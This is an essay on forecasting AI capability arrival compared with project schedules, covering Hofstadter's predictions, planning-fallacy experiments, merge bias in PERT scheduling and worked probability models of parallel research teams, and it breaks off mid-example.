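# Why AI capabilities can arrive earlier than forecast while projects finish later than planned

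## Two kinds of forecast and two directions of error

Hofstadter's law is the adage that a thing "always takes longer than you expect", even if you allowed for the law itself when you made your estimate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), and programmers often quote it as a warning about software deadlines. It is a weaker guide to progress in artificial intelligence, because forecasting what machines will be able to do is less like forecasting a project than it first seems. People who apply the law to AI reason that, since projects nearly always overrun, someone who expects machines to master a task by 2030 should probably say 2035 or 2040.

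Hofstadter introduced his law while discussing computer chess, rather than projects. People had once put a machine world champion about ten years off, as the AI pioneer Herbert Simon did in 1957, and ten years later it still looked more than ten years away. Those forecasts were guesses about when anyone at all would succeed. Builders already had their own adage. A character in Robert Heinlein's 1973 novel *Time Enough for Love* held that "Nothing ever gets built on schedule or within budget". People later applied Hofstadter's law to projects too, and it gained much of its authority there because late projects are so familiar. When people now apply it to AI again, they use their experience with kitchens and software releases to support a claim that began with a single case, chess.

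### How Hofstadter's own expectations fared

Another guess about chess in the same book was wrong in the opposite direction. Hofstadter predicted that no chess program would ever beat every human player. He thought a program that good would have to be generally intelligent, and might tell its opponent that it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, judged the guess "thoroughly disproved by the event" even before IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, since a program that had no grasp of strategy and couldn't discuss poetry could already beat almost anyone. Davis thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper, the power of a mind to step outside the game it is playing, but chess at the highest level turned out not to require that power.

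Hofstadter had a decent reason for the guess. Melanie Mitchell, a former student of his, recounts in a 2019 book that Eliot Hearst, a psychology professor and chess champion, had persuaded Hofstadter that experts recognise kinds of position at a glance, and that programs that only looked ahead through possible moves would never match them. Then computers became much faster, and looking ahead was enough. In 1979 Hofstadter also expected programs to write beautiful music eventually, but not soon. After the program EMI began composing in the style of Chopin, Hofstadter had a pianist play one of its mazurkas and a real Chopin mazurka at the Eastman School of Music, and many of the faculty mistook the program's piece for the Chopin. A single pair of pieces is weak evidence of a program's ability to compose, but the result terrified Hofstadter.

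By January 2007 Hofstadter was saying that progress was "happening a little faster than I would have thought". His examples were the chess champion, which he called a rather boring kind of program, and a car that had driven itself across the Nevada desert. He partly credited Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power per dollar. His surprise was mild and concerned narrow abilities, since the car still seemed to him closer to a thermostat than to a human mind.

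In *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 podcast interview, Kim asked what was so frightening about the new systems. Hofstadter answered that AI had once seemed to be the art of making very rigid machines behave as if they were fluid, a goal that felt "infinitely far away". Hofstadter had expected to wait hundreds of years for anything even remotely like a human mind, and had never imagined machines overtaking people. Then machines succeeded at chess, Go and translation, and later gave sensible replies to hard questions in ordinary language. Asked how soon machines might eclipse humanity, Hofstadter suggested five years or twenty, but also admitted to having no idea.

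*Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (Horgan, 2025) records the same shift toward earlier dates. In about 1993 Hofstadter wrote an essay, "Who will be we, in 2493?", asking whether humanity's successors would count as "us". A few years later he changed the year to 2093, and in June 2025 he was wondering about changing it to 2033. A horizon that shrinks from five centuries to eight years is hard to reconcile with the idea that everything takes longer than expected, although an essay title isn't a forecast and Hofstadter told Horgan that he could give no time frame.

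All this is one person's experience, much of it recalled after the fact, when people easily exaggerate how firmly they once believed something. The chess guess, at least, was in print from 1979. Whether an event is early or late depends on the forecast it is compared with. The machine chess champion came thirty years later than Simon forecast but much earlier than Hofstadter's view implied, since he thought such a machine would have to wait for general intelligence.

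### The terms

A *project schedule* is a prediction of when a particular team will finish a defined piece of work, such as a builder's promise to finish a new kitchen by the end of June. *Capability arrival* is the date on which any group first shows that a machine can do a specified thing, such as the day a phone first translated a printed menu through its camera. The builder's customer still has no kitchen if a rival firm finishes somebody else's in May, but menu translation has arrived no matter which company wrote the software.

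*Early arrival* means that an event happens before its forecast date, as when a parcel due on Thursday comes on Tuesday, and *late arrival* means that it happens after. If the forecast date is too early, the arrival is therefore late. *Lateness bias* is the supposed general tendency for things to take longer than forecast. Someone who adds a few months to any date they hear, whether for a tax refund or a cure for baldness, is assuming lateness bias.

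Let *F* be the forecast date and *A* the date of the event. Then *A* − *F* is negative if the event comes early and positive if it comes late. Someone who believes in lateness bias expects it to be positive for any kind of event. The most useful choice for *F* is the forecaster's median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. With that choice, about half of all events will come early even for an unbiased forecaster, so a single early arrival proves little about forecasters in general.

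Asterisk magazine's *Through a Glass Darkly* includes a table comparing when AI researchers expected machines to reach various milestones with when machines reached them. Machines gave good answers to questions with no definite correct answer in 2022, four years earlier than expected, and explained a program's moves in a computer game in the same year, also against an expected 2026. They played poker well enough to win the World Series in 2019 and wrote a passable essay for a high-school history class in 2023, both in the year expected. A song good enough for the US Top 40, expected in 2026, did not yet exist when the table was published. Lists like this are better evidence than anecdotes because they include the misses. They also depend on judgement, since someone has to decide when answers became "good", and a generous judge will find more early arrivals than a strict one.

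### The argument

The case against carrying lateness over from projects to capabilities runs as follows.

1. The evidence that things take longer than forecast comes from people predicting their own defined tasks.
2. Capability arrival depends on parallel attempts, exogenous compute growth and unexpected methods.
3. Forecasters give these too little weight.
4. So nobody can assume that capabilities will arrive later than forecast.

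*Parallel attempts* are separate efforts towards the same result, only one of which needs to succeed. *Exogenous compute growth* is growth in affordable computing power that comes from outside the effort being forecast. An *unexpected method* is a route to the result that the forecaster had not considered or had given almost no weight. The machine chess champion was possible partly because of faster chips that the industry was making anyway. IBM also built special chess hardware, but that was part of the effort itself. The machine relied on massive look-ahead, a method Hofstadter had dismissed.

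The planning fallacy is people's tendency to predict that their own task will go to plan, even when they know that similar tasks usually ran late. The bias seems to apply to people's own tasks, while outside observers tend to overestimate how long other people's work will take. Someone forecasting AI capabilities is predicting the work of strangers in several countries, which looks more like the outside observer's position than that of a person planning their own task.

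AI capabilities have sometimes arrived later than forecast too, which complicates this first step. Open Philanthropy (2016) documents widespread over-optimism among the field's founders. By one historian's account, most of them thought that ignorance of how people think was a minor problem that would be solved within a few years. A defender of the argument can answer that this forecast about capabilities was also a prediction about the founders' own work, which makes them rather like planners. That may be right, but it is safer to limit the first premise to people's own tasks, which are what the experiments studied, and to weigh AI's record of disappointment separately.

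Almost everyone agrees that rival groups, cheaper computing and new methods affect when capabilities arrive, but people disagree about how much. Ten groups that all run into the same obstacle don't make progress much faster than one, and faster chips do little for a problem that isn't limited by computing power.

Competition and cheaper chips make a capability arrive sooner, but they make it arrive earlier than forecast only if the forecaster underweighted them. A forecaster who correctly expects ten rival groups and a doubling of computing power every two years has already moved the date forward to allow for both. Hofstadter plainly made this kind of mistake about chess, but his case alone doesn't show that forecasters as a group do the same.

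The argument does count against the common habit of adding a fudge factor to an estimate for unknown unknowns, the things nobody has thought of. This is sensible for a bridge, since nearly all the surprises in building one are obstacles. With a capability, the surprise may be a shortcut, so uncertainty is a reason to widen the range of plausible dates at both ends. A forecaster who extends only the later end has assumed lateness bias without arguing for it.

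### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People draw two different conclusions from these premises. The weak conclusion is that a capability may well arrive before its forecast date, and that project overruns don't justify adding years to the forecast. The strong conclusion is that more than half of capabilities will arrive before the median date forecasters gave.

If the evidence from projects does not apply to capabilities, and a rival group or a new method can bring a capability forward, then early arrival is a real possibility. This weak conclusion holds whether or not forecasters habitually underweight anything. The strong conclusion requires that forecasters underweight the factors that speed capabilities up, and that the ones they overlook outweigh the obstacles they overlook. The four steps do not include this second requirement.

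Suppose a forecaster predicts that some capability will arrive in 2030. Overlooked rivals and cheaper chips would together bring the date forward by three years, and overlooked difficulties would push it back by five. Every premise in the argument is true of this forecaster, but the capability still arrives in 2032, two years late. If the three and the five were swapped, it would arrive in 2028. The premises don't establish which case is typical, so a person can consistently accept all of them and the weak conclusion but reject the strong one.

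"To be expected" also has to mean "more often than not" rather than "on average". If eight out of ten capabilities arrive two years early and the other two arrive twenty years late, most are early, but the average error is 2.4 years late. Reporting only the average or only the count would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the direction of the bias.

The two conclusions also need different evidence. A few well-documented early arrivals are enough to support the weak conclusion, and Hofstadter's chess guess is a fair start. Supporting the strong one requires collecting forecasts made in advance and counting all of them, including those whose dates have passed without the predicted capability arriving.

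### Learned pessimism

Capabilities might also arrive earlier than forecast because of learned pessimism among forecasters. Some researchers lived through the *AI winters*, periods of reduced funding and lowered expectations in AI, chiefly in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s to early 1990s. Their forecasts may show *anchoring*, which is starting an estimate from a salient number and adjusting too little from it. They may have started from the pace of those years and kept expecting slow progress after the pace had changed.

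AI capabilities could arrive earlier than forecast even if their arrival did not depend on parallel attempts, compute growth or unexpected methods. A single laboratory with no rivals might work on fixed hardware using a well-known method. If outsiders judged its prospects by how AI had progressed in 1988, and it worked faster than that, its results would still come earlier than they expected. Forecasters could also make this error without being influenced by past slow progress, since a newcomer who had never heard of an AI winter could overlook cheap computing as thoroughly as a veteran.

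*AlphaZero just wants to play* (2018), an article about a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, makes a related complaint. It argues that AI's advocates had "cried wolf too often", so people no longer recognized real breakthroughs. Critics had dismissed Deep Blue as fast calculation and said that a self-driving car from Stanford had managed "only" the desert. Such pessimism about what machines have already done is not quite the same as predicting too late a date for what they will do next, but the two may well go together, because someone who explains away each success has no reason to expect the next one sooner.

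The AI winters are a poor explanation for Hofstadter's forecast. He told Kim that his expectation of hundreds of years went back to the computers of about 1960, on which the slightest typing error ruined a program. That was well before the first winter. Davis also remembers that while Hofstadter was writing *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, funding agencies had more money for AI than there were researchers to take it. If anything anchored Hofstadter's forecast, it was the machines he had learned to program on as a teenager.

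## What the planning-fallacy studies measured

Much of the evidence behind the first premise, that lateness is a finding about people's own tasks, goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who named the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). They wrote it as a report for the Pentagon's research agency, and psychologists usually cite the 1979 version, a paper of the same title. They had noticed that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even after years of missing their own schedules, and that engineers do the same with power-station repairs. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but people often made the mistake even when they were penalized for it.

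### Inside and outside views

Kahneman and Tversky traced the mistake to the kind of information planners use. A publisher predicting a new novel's sales can consider its author and plot, or can look up how similar novels usually sell. Planners mostly take the first approach, going through the steps of the job and adding up the time. This is the *inside view*, forecasting from the details of the case at hand. The *outside view* is forecasting from how long similar cases took.

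Projects planned from the inside view tend to finish late because the plan usually describes a job in which nothing goes wrong. A builder will miss the planned date if materials arrive late, workers strike or the weather turns bad. Each of these problems may be unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be high. Planners who know this and add slack usually add too little, because they start from the original date and stay near it, an effect called anchoring.

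The report's remedy is to correct the forecaster's estimate with the formula *m* + *ρ*(*x* − *m*), where *m* is the average for similar cases, *x* is the forecaster's estimate, and *ρ* is the correlation between such estimates and actual outcomes. *ρ* is 0 if the estimates are worthless and 1 if they are perfect. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an expert expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books in its category average 4,000. If *ρ* is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 8,800 copies.

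This formula moves an estimate towards the average, which can make it later or earlier. If a kind of job usually takes twelve months, the same *ρ* changes a builder's estimate of six months to 8.4 and an estimate of eighteen months to 15.6. The outside view makes most plans later only because most planners start with estimates below the average.

Someone forecasting AI may have trouble finding *m* at all. Kahneman and Tversky listed the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, a capability arrival in medicine, as an essentially unique problem, with so little record of similar cases that an expert can use only the details of the case itself. For long-range questions they suggested estimating an average from neighbouring fields and adjusting it for trends, but the estimate then depends heavily on which fields the forecaster picks. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, report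 that the outside view has reduced overruns in large construction projects, but is most useful in the relatively rare cases where planners can easily identify comparable projects.

### Theses, bicycles and essays

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested Kahneman and Tversky's account in five studies of psychology students. They began by telephoning 37 students who were finishing an honours thesis. Each student predicted three submission dates: a best guess, the date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and the date if everything went as badly as it possibly could.

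The students' best guess averaged 33.9 days, but they took 55.5 days on average. Only 29.7% finished by their best-guess date, and fewer than half finished even by their worst-case date, which averaged 48.6 days away. These averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later, so the true overrun was larger. Still, students who expected to take longer than their classmates usually took longer, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77.

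A thesis is an unusually big job for a student, so the researchers next asked about essays, computer assignments and chores such as fixing a bicycle. Students expected to finish these in five or six days but took nine to eleven. They gave themselves about a 70% chance of meeting each date and met about 40% of them. In a third study, students thought aloud while choosing a date for a school project, and the results were close to what Kahneman and Tversky would have expected: about 71% of the students' thoughts were plans for doing the work, 7% were about past projects and 3% were about things that might go wrong.

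### Performers and observers

In the fourth study, the researchers tried to correct the bias. They gave 123 students either one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial, and the computer recorded when they finished without their knowledge. One group only predicted a finishing date. Another group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. The last group recalled this too, then worked out what finishing date their record implied for the tutorial and described a plausible way they might finish on that date.

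For the fifth study, the researchers recruited 123 new students as observers and assigned three to each of the unprompted performers. Each observer predicted when their performer would finish. All the observers saw the deadline and the performer's own predicted date. Some also saw the performer's plans, some saw their record with past assignments, and some saw both.

| Who predicted | Predicted days | Actual days | Average miss in days, early or late | Finished by the predicted date |
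|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performers without prompting | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29.3% |
| Performers who recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38.1% |
| Performers who linked the past to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60.0% |
| Observers | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 66–71% |

Recalling past experience did very little by itself. Linking it to the task removed the bias, but the average miss stayed at about two days because predictions that were too late now balanced those that were too early. Similarly, adding a year to every AI forecast could easily leave the typical forecast no closer to the truth, even if lateness bias were real and a year were the right amount.

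The performers finished 1.3 days later than they had predicted but 1.7 days earlier than the observers had predicted, so whether the work was late or early depended on whose forecast it was compared with. The observers' forecasts were also off by somewhat more on average than the performers', although the difference could have been due to chance.

About half of the observers mentioned the performer's past record when they explained their predictions, but only 2.4% of the performers did. Observers were also about four times as likely to mention possible problems. The record can't be the whole explanation, because observers who saw only the performer's plans still predicted 8.0 days. Buehler and colleagues suspected that performers are busy planning how to finish, whereas observers are deciding whether to believe someone else's promise.

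This result may not show that AI capabilities will arrive earlier than forecast, even though AI forecasters are also usually observers of other people's work, because the observers' mistake had a specific cause that may not be present elsewhere. The students said that they typically finished assignments about 1.3 days before the deadline. With deadlines of one and two weeks, that would mean finishing after roughly nine days on average, but they took about seven. Observers who relied on the students' record were therefore bound to predict too late a date. The researchers never learned why the students finished earlier than their record suggested.

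Buehler and colleagues warned that observers won't always be too pessimistic. Observers tend to base their predictions on past rates, so they should predict too early a finish when someone works more slowly than before. Likewise, if AI forecasters extrapolate from past progress, as people who remember the AI winters may do, capabilities will arrive earlier than forecast when the field speeds up and later when it slows down.

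### Waiting and working

The tutorial in the fourth study required about an hour of work, but students took almost a week to finish it. Those with a one-week deadline finished after 4.3 days on average, and those with a two-week deadline after 9.1 days. The students had misjudged when they would do the tutorial, and they put it off longer when the deadline was later.

Wiese and colleagues distinguish *performance time*, the time someone spends working on a task, from *completion time*, the date they finish it. People tend to be much more optimistic about completion time, which also depends on interruptions, competing duties and procrastination. Procrastination at one laboratory delays its own project but doesn't necessarily delay a capability that its rivals are also pursuing.

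The evidence for general optimism is much weaker in studies of performance time. *From Origami to Software Development* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2012) reviews studies from several fields and finds that underestimation was more common than overestimation in engineering and management, but not in psychology. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) reports no general tendency in either direction. It finds a median overrun of about 20% for software projects of at least 100 working hours, while time estimates for small software tasks were unbiased or even too high.

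Some of the difference between small and large tasks may come from sorting them by how long they took. Suppose several equally skilled workers do an identical job, and a manager predicts 100 hours for each. By luck, some take 130 hours and others take 70. If a researcher then classifies the jobs by actual hours, all the "large" jobs ran over and all the "small" ones finished early. Experiments that fix the size of the task in advance avoid this problem. In those experiments, people still underestimate larger tasks more, at least when all the tasks are fairly small.

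Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen also point to a selection effect. People are more likely to start a project if they are optimistic about it. Someone who realizes that repainting the kitchen cabinets means sanding, priming and three coats of paint may decide to keep the old colour. The projects that go ahead are disproportionately the ones whose planners guessed too low, so finished projects would show overruns even if people's guesses were unbiased overall. Forecasts of capabilities aren't selected in the same way, because a prediction that a machine will write a hit song by 2030 can be checked in 2030 even if nobody funded a project because of it.

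### Groups and teams

Large teams build AI systems, so research on how groups predict their own projects is relevant. In *Collaborative planning and prediction*, Buehler, Messervey and Griffin (2005) found that groups were too optimistic about joint projects, and that discussion made them more so by drawing their attention to what would help them succeed. According to The Psychologist, the researchers advised forecasters to collect individual predictions and combine them instead.

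Not every group behaves this way. In an earlier thesis, *The planning fallacy and group predictions* (2002), Messervey asked groups to predict how long they would need for an unfamiliar puzzle, and they overestimated. In a second study, groups underestimated after Messervey told them how long earlier groups had taken and offered money for finishing quickly. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe software professionals whose discussions made their predictions longer and more realistic, apparently because colleagues remembered activities that individuals had left out. The conflict may arise because students discussing a joint assignment are doing something rather different from engineers listing the parts of a familiar job.

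Outsiders can underestimate a team's working time even more than the team does. In one experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, teams built Lego models and predicted their members' combined working time. Pairs predicted 23 minutes and took 36, while teams of four predicted 30 and took 53. Students from another university then made predictions for the same teams, and expected the teams of four to need less combined time than the pairs. The teams of four overran these outside predictions by 140%. The outsiders had considered the benefits of cooperation but neglected the time needed to coordinate.

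An outsider who sees an AI company double its research staff and expects twice the progress would be making a similar mistake. The Lego experiment shows that outsiders don't always overestimate, although building Lego is very different from AI research and the experiment measured working time rather than a finishing date. In another study, people with a lot of experience of a voicemail system predicted that novices would take less time to use it than the novices themselves predicted. Experts may need to be careful about such predictions, because they can forget how hard something was before they knew how to do it.

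### Large projects

Most people who believe in lateness bias have bigger projects in mind than a voicemail system. In 1957, planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to complete it early in 1963 for $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million, as Buehler and colleagues recount. Bent Flyvbjerg's *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) reports that nine in ten megaprojects have cost overruns. Overruns affect private and public projects alike, and 70 years of data show no improvement.

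Flyvbjerg's more recent figures cover time as well as money. According to a Next Big Idea Club summary of his book with Dan Gardner, nearly 48% of big projects finished on budget, but only 8.5% finished both on budget and on time, which is fewer than one in five of those that kept to their budgets. Only 0.5% also delivered the expected benefits. The figures come from a database of more than 16,000 projects, according to WSJ's *‘How Big Things Get Done’ Review* (2023).

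Poor forecasting probably isn't the only cause of the overruns. Promoters may deliberately promise a low price and an early finish to win approval, as Buehler and colleagues acknowledge. A promoter who does this hasn't committed the planning fallacy, because they never believed the date. The overruns are still a good reason to distrust the published schedule of a new railway, but they are weaker evidence about the beliefs of a forecaster who isn't seeking approval for a project.

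Unlike a student's essay, a large project involves many firms, much as a field of research involves many laboratories. But the firms building an airport are doing different parts of one job. One lays the runway and another installs the baggage system, and the airport can't open until both have finished, so the project can be late even with hundreds of firms working on it. Dozens of laboratories pursuing the same capability are making parallel attempts, and don't have to wait for one another.

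The objection is stronger when all the laboratories depend on the same outside input, such as electricity or a particular kind of chip, because a single late supplier can then delay the whole field.

### AI projects that ran late

Fast progress in AI hasn't made AI companies' schedules reliable. OpenAI had to delay a $20 billion data centre near the Georgia coast after a problem with the utility (Skibell, 2026, *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*). The site would use three times as much electricity as the city of Atlanta. By late July, up to half of the data-centre capacity planned for 2026 was at risk of delay (Patrizio, 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed*).

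By October, a regulatory-information firm had counted at least 47 large American data-centre projects that had been delayed, been withdrawn or failed to win approval that year, according to 정 (2026), *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, a Korean summary of a Financial Times story. The count includes abandoned projects, so it doesn't show how many were late. The article also reports that Oracle had warned its partners in a New Mexico data centre that the power supply might come late, but had kept the original date for starting operations. Oracle may have had enough slack in its schedule, but a planner who expects a delay and keeps the date is acting much as the students did.

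Model releases also run late. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company's promised open-weight model, which anyone could download and run, would come out later in the summer instead of in June. On July 11, a few days before the new launch date, Altman postponed it again to allow more safety tests. OpenAI released the model on August 5, about three weeks after the second planned date. The delay did not hold up the arrival of downloadable reasoning models, because other groups, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, had released theirs months earlier.

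### Forecasting other people's work

The planning-fallacy studies are most useful to an AI forecaster when a company announces a date for its own product. The forecaster can then take the outside view by checking how late the company's earlier products were and expecting a similar delay. The same method applies when a utility promises to connect a data centre by a certain date.

Applying the same correction to capability arrival would be a mistake. The thesis students took 64% longer to finish than they expected, and the same overrun would move a capability forecast from five years away to more than eight. But the forecaster hasn't promised to build anything and may already have allowed for obstacles.

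Observers often rely on what performers tell them, so the two groups' predictions are not fully independent. In the fifth study, the observers' predictions correlated at about 0.6 with the performers'. Someone who forecasts AI progress mainly from laboratories' announced plans will probably adopt some of the laboratories' optimism, even without a stake in the result. The observers in the study added three days to the performers' dates, which turned out to be too much. An AI forecaster can't work out from this study how much to add to a laboratory's date.

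The first premise holds up fairly well, as long as it doesn't mean people are late with everything. People are too optimistic about when they will finish many of their own tasks, and the organizers of large projects are too optimistic about theirs, or claim to be. This gives little support to lateness bias as a general rule for capabilities. It also doesn't make early arrival more likely than late arrival, because the observers who guessed too late were relying on a record of past work that happened to be slower than the work they were predicting.

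Outsiders do seem better at judging how uncertain a date is. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe software developers who were far too sure of predictions about their own tasks, even with records of their past errors available. Other developers who saw the same records gave much more realistic ranges. People's ranges are usually too narrow. In the studies Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer, but the answer typically fell outside more than a quarter of the time. This is another reason to widen the range of dates for a capability at both ends.

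## Needing every step or needing one success

Projects would often run late even if planners judged each step correctly. Suppose a kitchen renovation has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of finishing on time. If the steps are independent, meaning that a delay in one doesn't change the chance of a delay in another, the chance that all ten finish on time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Now suppose ten laboratories are each trying to build a robot that can fold a fitted sheet, and each has a 10% chance of succeeding this year. The chance that they all fail is also 0.9¹⁰, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%, even though each laboratory will probably fail.

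The 35% figure is a little pessimistic for the kitchen, because a step that finishes early can make up for one that finishes late. But people often waste the time they gain. If the tiler finishes on Tuesday but reports finishing on Thursday, the plumber still comes on Friday. Trietsch and Baker (2011), in *PERT 21*, examined records from a house-building project and found suspiciously many tasks recorded as taking exactly as long as planned, apparently because workers who finished early often reported finishing on time.

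### Betting on marbles

People tend to overestimate the chance that all of several things will happen and underestimate the chance that any of them will. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, found this by asking people to choose between gambles. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, a report that became a famous article in *Science* the next year, describe the bets:

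| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Draw red once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Players put each marble back before drawing again. Most preferred betting on seven reds in a row to betting on the single draw, and preferred the single draw to at least one red in seven, so they chose the less likely event both times. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to anchoring on the 90% or 10% chance of red on each draw. Anchoring may not be the whole explanation, since Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, found signs that people use several strategies to judge the chance that a set of events will all happen.

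The bets differed by only two percentage points, so these choices show the direction of the mistake but very little about its size. The players also knew the chance of success on each draw and how many draws they had, while someone forecasting AI knows neither.

Tversky and Kahneman applied the finding to planning, where people overestimate the chance that every step will go right. They also applied it to breakdowns. A nuclear reactor fails if any essential part fails, and people underestimate that risk. Tversky and Kahneman didn't discuss rival inventors, but the chance that at least one inventor succeeds is calculated the same way as the chance that at least one part fails.

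### Merge bias

When parallel tasks must all finish, such as building an airport's runway and its baggage system, waiting for the slowest one adds a delay called *merge bias*.

*Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, from the US Congress's auditors at GAO, gives the example of two tests that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is 36%, and adding a third such test lowers the chance that all finish on time to 22%. The paper also describes a Coast Guard ship whose delivery milestone depended on 57 converging tasks or chains of tasks. Even if each had been 99% likely to be on time, and all were independent, the milestone would have had only a 56% chance of being met on time. The milestone was already five days behind, and nobody had done a risk analysis of the schedule.

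The best-known scheduling method of the period, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), ignored merge bias. A team of consultants and US Navy staff published it in 1959 for the Polaris missile programme. PERT finds the chain of tasks expected to take longest and adds up their average times, but another chain may turn out to be slower. *M-PERT. A manual project duration estimation technique for teaching scheduling basics* (Ballesteros-Pérez, 2017) explains this with dice. One die averages 3.5, but the higher of two dice averages about 4.5. If each roll is the number of days a task takes, a planner who allows 3.5 days for two parallel tasks has estimated each one correctly, but finishing both will take about a day longer than planned on average.

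PERT's inventors admitted in their original paper that its expected times were "always too small". According to Ballesteros-Pérez, MacCrimmon and Ryavec confirmed in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* (1964) that PERT's average is too optimistic unless one chain is clearly longer than the rest.

Some projects run late because they have to wait for their slowest step, so their overruns need no psychological explanation. This is another reason not to expect the same delays in capabilities. When rival teams pursue the same capability, it arrives as soon as one of them succeeds. If each team's finishing time were a die roll, the arrival date would be the lower roll, which averages about 2.5 for two dice, compared with 3.5 for a single die.

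### The first of ten teams

Suppose ten teams are working separately on the same capability. Each plans to finish in five years, but each team's actual time has a median of eight years, so the typical team will be three years late.

The teams' times also vary a lot. Suppose they are *lognormal*, which means that their logarithms follow the usual bell curve, and that the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.8. About two thirds of teams would then take between 3.6 and 18 years. The median time to the first success comes from four steps:

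1. Let *F* be the chance that one team has succeeded by time *t*. The chance that none of the ten has succeeded is (1 − *F*)¹⁰.
2. At the median time to the first success, this chance is 0.5. So 1 − *F* is the tenth root of 0.5, which is 0.933, and *F* is 0.067.
3. On a bell curve, 6.7% of cases lie more than 1.5 standard deviations below the middle.
4. The logarithm of *t* is therefore ln 8 − 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.08 − 1.20 = 0.88, and *t* = e^0.88, or about 2.4 years.

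The first success comes less than halfway through the teams' five-year schedules. Each team has only a 28% chance of finishing on schedule, but there is a 96% chance that at least one of the ten will. Most of the projects therefore run badly late, even though the capability arrives early. If all ten had to finish, as the parts of an airport do, the median wait would be more than 26 years.

A lognormal with this much spread is fairly realistic for ordinary tasks. Trietsch and Baker report that lognormal curves fit task times from many kinds of project, after accounting for people hiding early finishes. The median log standard deviation in those records was about 0.83. But the lowest was about 0.36, and at that value the first of the ten teams to finish would need 4.7 years, only slightly less than planned. The records also cover tasks within projects, and research on an unsolved problem may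 vary more or less.

Even if each team had an independent 50% chance of never succeeding, the median time to the first success would rise only to about 3.3 years. The assumption that the teams are equally good matters more. If one team has a median of eight years and the other nine have medians of twenty, the median time to the first success rises to about five years. Counting the companies that have announced a project could therefore be misleading if only one of them has the staff and computers to finish it.

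### Correlated attempts

The example's least realistic assumption is that the teams are independent. AI laboratories buy similar chips, and their researchers read the same papers and move between laboratories. Even if the teams never communicated, a problem that was harder than it looked would be harder for all of them. A forecaster who doesn't know how hard the problem is should expect the teams' completion times to be correlated for that reason alone.

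We can include this in the example by splitting the variation in each team's time into a shared part, which multiplies every team's time by the same factor, and a private part, which is each team's own luck. The logarithm of each team's time has a variance of 0.8², or 0.64. If three quarters of that is shared, private luck has a variance of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.4. With shared luck at its median, the fastest of the ten teams would take about 8 × e^(−1.5 × 0.4), or 4.4 years. Letting shared luck vary lowers the median slightly, to 4.3 years.

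| Number of teams | Median years to first success, independent | With three quarters of the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

Ten teams that share this much of their variance are worth slightly less than three independent ones, but they would still probably beat the five-year plan. If about 85% of the variance is shared, the first success comes at five years, as planned. If all of it is shared, the ten teams finish together after a median of eight years, no sooner than one team would alone.

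Correlation has a similar effect on the ten laboratories with the folding robot. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an obstacle that blocks everyone, such as a kind of touch sensor that nobody can make yet. For each laboratory's overall chance to stay at 10%, its chance without the obstacle must be 20%. The chance of at least one success is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 45%, instead of 65%. If the original 10% was estimated without allowing for the obstacle, the chance of at least one success falls to about 33%.

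Shared luck makes it less likely that any step of a project goes wrong. If the ten steps of the kitchen were either all on time or all late, depending on the foreman, the chance of all ten being on time would be 90% instead of 35%. So the difference between needing every step and needing one success is largest when outcomes are independent. It shrinks as luck becomes shared, because the chance that every step succeeds rises and the chance that at least one attempt succeeds falls.

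Tasks in real projects share a lot of luck. Trietsch and Baker used a family of five projects to test the usual assumption that tasks in a project are independent. Under that assumption, three of the five each had less than a 1% chance of taking as little or as much total time as it did. Their own model multiplies all the task times in a project by a common factor, like the shared part above. Rival laboratories have different managers, so they may have less in common than tasks on one building site. It's hard to measure how much they share, because each capability arrives only once.

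### Parallel research on purpose

Some funders have deliberately paid for parallel attempts. The economist Richard Nelson studied the practice for the US Air Force at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he concluded that parallel projects make most sense when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

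*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) sets out a worked example that Nelson published in 1961. In it, the Air Force wants a new fighter plane. A prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and shows whether its design is good or poor. A design has a 40% chance of being good. A good design needs another 20 months and $50 million, while a poor one needs another 50 months and $100 million.

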